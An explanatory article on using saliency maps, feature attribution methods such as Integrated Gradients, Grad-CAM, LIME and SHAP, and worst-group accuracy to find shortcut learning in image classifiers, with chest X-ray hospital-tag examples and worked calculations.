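# Saliency maps and global bias analysis for debugging image classifiers

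## Hidden faults in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one or more classes from a fixed list, such as species of bird, types of skin lesion, or the findings a radiologist might report on a chest X-ray. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule the program follows. The program can follow a bad rule and still give mostly right answers. A classifier for pneumonia, for instance, may respond to the tag that a hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays.

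Two kinds of tools help people find such faults. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the network's prediction for that image. Global bias analysis looks for features that the predictions depend on across a class or a whole dataset. "Bias" here means model bias, a systematic dependence on a feature that should not decide the answer. It is unrelated to the constant, also called a bias, that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. Model bias is called social bias when the feature is a trait of people, such as sex or skin colour.

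### From pixels to class scores

To a network, an image is an array of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The network passes these through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one number per class, the class score. Where the classes exclude one another, a function called softmax turns the scores s(1), …, s(K) into probabilities:

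p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))]

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so a classifier usually applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), to each finding's score s separately to get the probability of that finding.

The weights in the sums come from training. Developers feed the network labelled images, compute a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and adjust the weights to minimize the average loss over the training set. The network can therefore learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the lung or bird in the image. A mark in the corner may lower the loss sooner than a faint shadow on a lung.

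### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but has no basis in the task. A network that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that work on test images from the same source as the training images but fail on images that differ systematically. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance accuracy when the positions changed. Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes in training, so the data gave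 no reason to prefer one rule over another.

The same failure goes by several names. The term *Clever Hans predictor* refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues unrelated to the sums. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied the comparison to machine-learning models, including an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that researchers on shortcut learning, simplicity bias, Clever Hans effects and robust optimisation mostly cite work from their own group, although they all have the same goal.

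The hospital tag example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Technicians at each site lay a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between sites. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, and heat maps of its activity highlighted the token.

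A classifier can rank patients well for pneumonia just by recognizing which hospital they came from. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It did better on the combined images because it could also use differences between the hospitals to rank patients.

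The heat maps that highlighted the token came from the network trained to identify hospitals, so they do not prove, as is often suggested, that the pneumonia network used the token itself. The hospital could also be identified without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would have left the shortcut in place. Still, a pneumonia classifier whose score rises when a certain hospital's token is in the corner is a convenient example, and it will be the example from here on.

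It is fairly well established that a correlation between hospital and disease in the training data causes a network to rely on the hospital. Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from these hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. Strengthening the link, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, raised the first score to 0.899 and lowered the second to 0.641.

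Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found the same relation for a feature people cannot see. They recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection, at 22 different JPEG settings. They matched each class to one setting and varied the probability that its images received that setting. As this probability rose, the networks encoded the compression settings more clearly, and their accuracy on the original test images fell, markedly at high probabilities. Their accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial link between class and setting.

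Most of the documented cases outside the laboratory come from medicine. According to *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device correctly identified 84.1% of harmless moles as harmless, but only 45.8% of the same moles after they were marked with violet surgical ink. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) scored an AUC of 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and 0.77 on patients who did not. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed that COVID-19 classifiers built like those published that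 year used the left-right markers on the X-rays and lost half of their predictive performance on outside data.

Larger and newer models also have this problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays that showed none, then ran current multi-disease and foundation models (large models pretrained for many uses) on the results. Adding one disease raised the predicted probability of unrelated ones. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the generator often enlarged the heart without being told to, but this would hardly explain why adding fluid to the lungs raised the predicted probability of a hernia. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report signs of a drain shortcut in a medical vision-language model with a respectable overall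 AUC of 0.839. Their evidence is weaker: three of five images they checked by eye had a drain that the annotations missed.

A correlation in the data does not by itself show a fault in the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the classifier may not use a spurious correlation, and that hospital information can be readable from a network's internal features without affecting the diagnosis. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports a small experiment on an attention head, a component that weights some patches of the image over others. The head concentrated on the text-bearing corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, but disabling the equivalent head in a diagnostic network changed 4.9% of predictions for those images and 5.2% for the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the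 signal in other components. That is possible, but the head behaved this way in a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays, so its attention to the text is poor evidence of a learned diagnostic shortcut.

### Why average accuracy conceals the fault

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of land birds, and the classifier has learned to go by the background.

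| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 950 | 98% | 931 |
| Land birds on water | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 951 |

The classifier has an overall accuracy of 95.1% but is wrong about most land birds on water. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the images, so a group that makes up 5% of the images can lower it by at most five points. At a wetland reserve where half of the land birds appeared against water, the same classifier's accuracy would be 69%.

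To compute worst-group accuracy, one splits the test images by class and suspect feature, measures the accuracy on each combination, and reports the lowest, here 40%, regardless of how many images each combination contains. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made this a standard measure, along with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A conventionally trained network had 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on the worst group. It made no errors on the training images, even in the rarest group, so the fault could not be detected from training accuracy. Researchers still report both average and worst-group accuracy; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity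 Sets* (2025) does so on Waterbirds and on a version with corrected labels.

To use the measure, somebody must suspect the background and give every test image a group label that records whether the suspect feature is present. Estimates for rare groups are also noisy. With 50 images, for example, an accuracy of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Delzer and Bender found that the shortage of images from rare groups made it unreliable to choose between models.

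A classifier can perform poorly on a group of images without relying on a shortcut. In the hip-fracture data of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the classifier caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, most likely because subtle fractures are hard to see. A shortcut can also cause a performance gap between groups of people. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of the difference in pneumothorax detection between male and female patients to chest drains. When drains were balanced between the sexes, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

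Testing a classifier at another hospital helps, as the Indiana figures show, but it only exposes shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in external images too. If either is correlated with disease at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test.

### Three places where a fault can enter

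Training searches for parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X, Y; θ) over images X and labels Y. The trained model then computes a prediction f(x; θ) for a new image x. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by which of these quantities is faulty.

- **Training data (X or Y).** Some labels are wrong, or the images contain a spurious correlation, as when every bird in the collection appears against a blue sky. The hospital tag belongs here.
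- **Model parameters (θ).** The data are sound but the weights are not, for example because a programming error has reset some layers to their random starting values.
- **Test-time inputs (x).** The classifier receives images unlike those it learned from, or images that went through different preprocessing. One department at Mount Sinai stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white; a network trained only on conventional X-rays would meet this fault on its first day there.

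All of these faults can produce the same wrong diagnosis, but they require different repairs. An explanation method that exposes one kind of fault may be useless for another. Most of the evidence on saliency maps and global methods concerns spurious correlations in the training data.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes the model's output on a single image. For the pneumonia classifier, a saliency map marks the parts of an X-ray that raised the pneumonia score, perhaps with a bright spot on the tag. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a class or a whole dataset, such as whether the classifier generally uses the tag. It might be a number, such as the average rise in the score when the tag is present.

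One map with a bright corner doesn't show whether the tag matters for two patients in a thousand or for half of them, and a doctor can't tell from a global figure whether the tag affected a particular patient's result. In practice people alternate between the two. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners and found that they formed a hypothesis from a single image and then checked it on more. Some wanted a summary, for instance that the model had used the pixels of a cactus in 80% of the images it classified as a certain desert woodpecker. Heat maps alone are not enough to produce such a summary, because a person or a program has to recognise the marked pixels as a cactus.

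### Confirming, discovering and correcting

"Debugging" covers three jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

Confirming a fault starts with identifying a specific feature that might be causing it. The cleanest test changes only that feature. In the ink study, researchers photographed the same moles before and after marking them. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, and as a control swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the prediction significantly more than swapping the patches.

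Discovering a fault requires identifying a possible cause without knowing in advance what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of subgroups prepared in advance protects only against failures its author thought of. A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the classifier's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Automatically grouping the images by the network's internal features recovered that pattern, with drains in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one, but was of little help on a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that slicing the data by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. Discovery is much harder to evaluate fairly than checking for a suspected fault,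 because a person who already knows about the tag will see it in a heat map that a newcomer would have learned nothing from.

Correcting a fault means changing the data or the model so that the model no longer depends on the feature responsible. The correction has to be tested on the model's predictions, for the worst-performing group or at another hospital, because a tidier saliency map does not show that it worked. Many correction methods need group labels, as Delzer and Bender point out, so they cannot be used until someone has identified the feature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that the scanner or the hospital may be correlated with how ill the patients really are, so forcing a network to ignore it can remove a shortcut, useful medical information, or both.

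## How saliency maps are computed

Computing a saliency map requires a trained network, one image and one class. The methods also work on text and tables, so their general name is feature attribution. The image is a list of pixel values x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the class score is S(x). Most methods explain the score rather than the probability, because when classes are mutually exclusive, a pixel can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the score of another. A probability p also changes at a rate of only p(1 − p) as its own score rises, so it hardly changes at p = 0.99.

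A function of two inputs brings out most of the differences between the methods:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Let x₁ be 1 when the hospital's metal token appears on a chest X-ray and 0 when it doesn't, and define x₂ the same way for a line of text the hospital prints on its images. Either mark alone raises the pneumonia score from 0 to its maximum of 1. This X-ray has both, so the input is (1, 1). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network with the same behaviour to show what several popular methods miss.

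### Gradients at the image

The earliest gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Backpropagation computes these derivatives, just as it computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight during training. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel. The original method keeps the one with the largest absolute value, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

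The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. At (1, 1) the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the ceiling, so a slight change to either mark leaves f at 1. Both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, although f is 1 only because of these marks. This is called saturation, where the function changes a good deal on the way to the image but has flattened out by the time it gets there. The function need not flatten completely. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), 1 − exp(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

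Saturation matters for finding shortcuts because the cues are often redundant. In an NIH X-ray, for example, many regions can each be used to identify the hospital. When many cues push a score in the same direction, the score can saturate, and the gradient for each cue may be small.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the plain gradient is the weight wᵢ for every image, while the product wᵢxᵢ is the pixel's term in the sum. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the product implicitly compares the image with an all-zero image. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero. Zero means black in a raw image file, but preprocessing often shifts the values so that zero means mid-grey.

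The product is still 0 for both marks at (1, 1), but it can be far too large just past a threshold. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, x − 10), an input slightly above 10 gets a score slightly above 10, although the output is barely above 0.

**SmoothGrad** deals with a different problem. Gradients can differ sharply between two images that look identical, which gives maps a speckled appearance. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

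M = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The averaging works with any gradient-based method, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) also applied it to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, both described below. If the derivatives keep their signs, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Sarpong and Commey note that this is no longer true if the derivatives' absolute values are averaged instead, as many programs do.

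The noise is usually too small to fix saturation. With 15% noise added to each of x₁ and x₂, their sum falls below 1 about once in a million draws, so the averaged gradient at (1, 1) is about 0.000001.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around the flat region by adding up gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the image x:

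IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the baseline into the image in m equal steps and computes the gradient at each blend. For each pixel, it then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's value minus its baseline value.

For the two marks with baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α), where f = min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 0.5 over the path, so each mark gets 0.5.

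The two attributions sum to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This is completeness:

IG₁ + … + IG_d = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the score changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂S/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in the score, and integrating each term separately gives the attributions, so the attributions sum to the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. The token's attribution of 0.5 accounts for half a point of the change in score. The entries of a plain gradient need not sum to this change.

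Completeness is also a check on the arithmetic. With only five steps, the two marks get 0.4 each and the total is 0.2 too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off.

The credit can be split between the token and the text in many ways that give the same total, so shares of 1 and 0, or 0.9 and 0.1, would be just as complete. A path that adds the token first gives it all the credit, because f has already reached its maximum when the text is added. The argument for the straight line is symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Even so, a complete map can credit pixels that the network does not need.

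### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and for object recognition they use a black image. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its elephant score was zero. With that picture as the baseline, the map would include traces of the alteration.

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that matches the baseline receives zero attribution. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore misses the body of a black object, as Wang and colleagues note. On a chest X-ray, air is dark and metal is white, so a black baseline tends to understate the importance of the lungs and overstate that of the token. Other possible baselines are a white image, random pixels, or a blurred copy of the image. A method called expected gradients uses many training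 images as baselines in turn and averages the resulting maps. Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs" and prefer a blurred or average image. They report that switching from a zero to a mean baseline can reverse the sign of most attributions. But a blurred baseline still contains a pale smudge where the token was, so part of the token's effect disappears from the map.

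No baseline is neutral, because attributions explain the difference in score between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), an X-ray with the token but no text, its score is already 1, so there is no difference to explain and both marks get 0. For someone who suspects the tag, a natural baseline is the same X-ray with the tag painted out. Only the painted pixels can then receive any attribution, and by completeness their attributions sum to the change in score caused by painting out the tag.

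Several variants of Integrated Gradients integrate along a different path. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives first, which reduces speckle but no longer guarantees equal attributions for interchangeable inputs. XRAI does not change the path, but sums the attributions over regions of the image.

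### Altered backward rules

Most image classifiers contain a great many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the signal from the layer above if its own input was positive, and blocks it otherwise. Two older methods change this rule. For a signal of 2 or −2 arriving from above:

| Input to the unit | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
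|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input and the signal itself are both positive. Its maps look crisp, but their values no longer correspond to any change in the score, and inputs that count against the class can disappear from the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Guided backpropagation also doesn't solve saturation. The saturation example can be written as the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and at (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so no signal passes back to x₁ or x₂.

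**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** replaces derivatives with shares. It starts with the class score as the relevance of the output and hands it down layer by layer. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the output of unit i times the weight from i to j.

If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes down 4 and 2. If it received 2 and −1.9, the denominator (the sum of the contributions) is only 0.1, so it passes down 120 and −114. These still sum to 6, but they would dominate the map. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, though this loses some relevance. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers, and the choice changes the resulting map.

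For ReLU networks without additive constants, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input and has the same problem with saturation. In the example, the constant 1 in the formula absorbs all the relevance, so both marks get 0.

**DeepLIFT**, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity on the image with its activity on a reference input, or baseline. At a nonlinear unit, it replaces the derivative used in backpropagation with the ratio of the two changes, Δoutput/Δinput. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each mark gets 0.5. A single backward pass therefore gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients in this example.

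The drawback is that the result can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function. Simplified for positive inputs, one is ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and the other is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂). At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT and LRP as independent of the implementation under their standard rules, but the counterexample shows that this is not true in general.

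### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, on coarser grids. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their map from the last convolutional layer, where the features are most meaningful and still have a location. For each feature map Aₖ:

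αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions (i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one feature map has the value 4 at the token and a weight α of 0.5, and another has the value 3 at the heart and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the token and −0.6 at the heart. The final step changes negative values to 0, so the heart gets a value of 0. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows the location of evidence for the class but not of evidence against it.

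In the networks of the original study, the last layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A small token can therefore share a cell with the shoulder behind it. Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because programs smoothly enlarge this grid to the size of the image. An earlier layer may give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps distinguish classes less well. At the last layer, the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph highlight different animals, whereas the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Multiplying the two kinds of map keeps the fine detail of guided backpropagation in the regions that Grad-CAM highlights.

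Averaging the gradients can also erase a feature. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it on the right, its average gradient may be near zero, and the pattern disappears from the map. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradients and feature maps position by position.

### Removing regions: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the fall in the score, S(x) − S(x without the patch). This difference directly measures what the patch adds to the rest of the picture. When cues are redundant, the difference is zero, because covering either the token or the text leaves the other visible and f stays at 1.

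To catch such cases, a program has to remove combinations of regions. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many to try in combination, so the program first groups neighbouring pixels into, say, 50 regions. A mask z then records which regions are kept (zᵢ = 1) and which are replaced by grey or another filler (zᵢ = 0).

**LIME** draws many random masks, runs the network on each masked image x_z, and fits a linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ to the scores. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

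Σ_z π(z) [S(x_z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for using many regions,

where the weight π(z) is larger for masks that remove less. The coefficient φᵢ estimates how much region i adds to the score in pictures similar to this one. What counts as similar has a large effect. With no penalty and equal weights for all four masks of the token and text, LIME gives each mark 0.5. With weights of 1 for the intact image, 0.5 for each image missing one mark and 0.1 for the image missing both, it gives each mark 0.2. As the last weight approaches zero, so do the coefficients, because the fit then sees only the flat part of the function.

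**SHAP** is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(T) be the score when only the regions in the set T are visible. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where T runs over all sets without i. This amounts to revealing the regions in every possible order and averaging the rise in the score when region i appears. With the token first, the token gets 1 and the text 0; with the text first, it is the other way round. The average is 0.5 each, and the values are complete by construction.

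Shapley values can differ from Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output, 1, to x₁. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning their attributions sum to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

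With 50 regions there are 2⁵⁰ masks, about a quadrillion. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample. It runs the same regression as LIME without the penalty, forces g to match the network on the intact and the fully masked image, and weights a mask that keeps m of the d regions by

(d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)],

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions from d. Over all masks, this regression returns the exact Shapley values.

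The results of all three methods depend on how the image is divided into regions and what replaces a hidden region. If the token shares a region with the shoulder, the map highlights both together. A grey square where the lung should be is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real X-rays.

Some versions of SHAP avoid unnatural images by averaging the score over realistic images that share the visible regions. This is risky for debugging because it can credit regions the network doesn't use. Suppose the network uses only the token, but the token and the text always appear together. Realistic images with the text then also contain the token, so the text receives half the credit. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat replacing hidden regions without regard to such correlations as the natural choice for debugging.

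### Cost and display

The methods differ greatly in how often they have to run the network. In this table a pass is one run, forward or backward.

| Method | Passes per map | Token, text | Settings that change the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0 | Absolute value, colour channels |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0 | Which pixel value counts as zero |
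| SmoothGrad | n forward, n backward | About 0 | Amount of noise, n |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20–300 of each | 0.5, 0.5 | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0 | Treatment of negative signals |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0 | Rule for each layer |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.5, 0.5 | Reference input |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Not applicable | Layer |
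| Occlusion | 1 forward per patch | 0, 0 | Patch size, filler |
| LIME | 1 forward per mask, often about 1,000 | Depends on weights | Regions, filler, weights |
| Shapley values | 2^d forward, or a sample | 0.5, 0.5 | Regions, filler |

Displaying attributions as an image involves further choices, such as whether to show their sign. Adebayo and colleagues distinguish absolute-value maps, which show only the size of an attribution, from diverging maps, which use separate colours for positive and negative values. The sign can be medically relevant. On a retinal photograph of a patient with diabetes, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them, and concluded that the network was focusing on the boundaries. An absolute-value map would have marked both the edges and the insides as important.

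Most programs also rescale each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. A tag that raises the pneumonia score by 0.05 can then look as bright as one that raises it by 5. Rescaling discards the information that completeness provides, so a reader needs the sum of the attributions over the tag, as well as the map, to judge whether the tag matters.

### Vision transformers and minimal regions

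Many current classifiers are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A typical one cuts the image into 196 patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Attention then mixes information between the patches, and an additional class token collects the information used for classification. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP work unchanged on these models because they only require an input and a score.

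Attention rollout makes a saliency map from the attention weights. It combines the weights from all layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and I, the identity matrix, accounts for the information each patch keeps. The class score does not appear in this product, so an image gets the same map for pneumonia as for a hernia. Sarpong and Commey add that different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction. A version of LRP for transformers instead starts from the class score and passes it back through the attention layers and the rest of the network.

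Grad-CAM needs a grid, which a vision transformer's image patches supply, but it seems to work badly on these models. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidence networks lost when they were given only the parts of an image that the map highlighted. The average drop for Grad-CAM was 0.15 on three convolutional networks and 0.79 on two vision transformers.

Their own method, DD-CAM, asks which feature maps or patches are enough to preserve the prediction. It borrows delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to the part responsible. Suppose that there are eight patches and the prediction needs only patches 2 and 4:

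1. Set patches 1 to 4 to zero. The prediction changes, so restore them. Set 5 to 8 to zero. The prediction survives, so discard them.
2. Of the remaining four, removing either half changes the prediction. Test them one by one. Patch 1 turns out to be unnecessary.
3. Repeat with patches 2, 3 and 4. Patch 3 is unnecessary too.
4. Removing either 2 or 4 now changes the prediction, so the search stops.

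DD-CAM then weights each remaining patch by how much the class score drops when only that patch is removed, and scales the weights so that they sum to 1. For M units, the search takes on the order of M log M tests in good cases and M² in the worst case.

Some convolutional networks add up the contributions of their feature maps at the end. For these, DD-CAM tests each map once, which can leave a superfluous map in place, although Khadka and colleagues state that none remains. Suppose three maps contribute 1, 5 and −5.5 to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, which is therefore 0.5. Removing the first or the second reverses the prediction, so both stay. Removing the third raises the lead to 6, so DD-CAM drops it. The first could now be removed without changing the prediction, but DD-CAM does not test it again.

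DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons with seven related methods, including average drop on the vision transformers, where it scored 0.08. It took roughly 50 to 170 times as long as Grad-CAM, depending on the type of network. Average drop favours DD-CAM because maps that preserve the prediction score well on it, and DD-CAM's search is designed to find such maps.

A minimal set can be misleading in debugging because an image may have more than one. If either the token or the text is enough on its own, the search discards whichever it tests first and gives the other all the weight. The resulting map correctly shows what is sufficient, but a reader could easily conclude that the network ignores the discarded mark.

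Khadka and colleagues also compared maps for 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.26 for DD-CAM, 0.18 for the next best method and 0.06 for Grad-CAM. These figures measure agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness to the network, so a faithful map would score close to zero if the classifier relied on the token in the corner.

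## Randomisation and stability tests of saliency maps

If a saliency map has a bright spot on the hospital's token, the pneumonia classifier may have used the token, or the saliency method may mark any small bright object on a dark background. The map alone doesn't show which is true. Randomisation tests destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Stability tests make changes that don't affect the prediction and check whether the map stays the same.

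### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomisation tests in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer, which computes the class scores, and working down until no learned weights remain. After each step, the test recomputes the saliency map for the same image and compares it with the original. A variant of this test randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact.

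The other test is to shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 3, and train a new network until it gets over 95% of the training images right. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be used to explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

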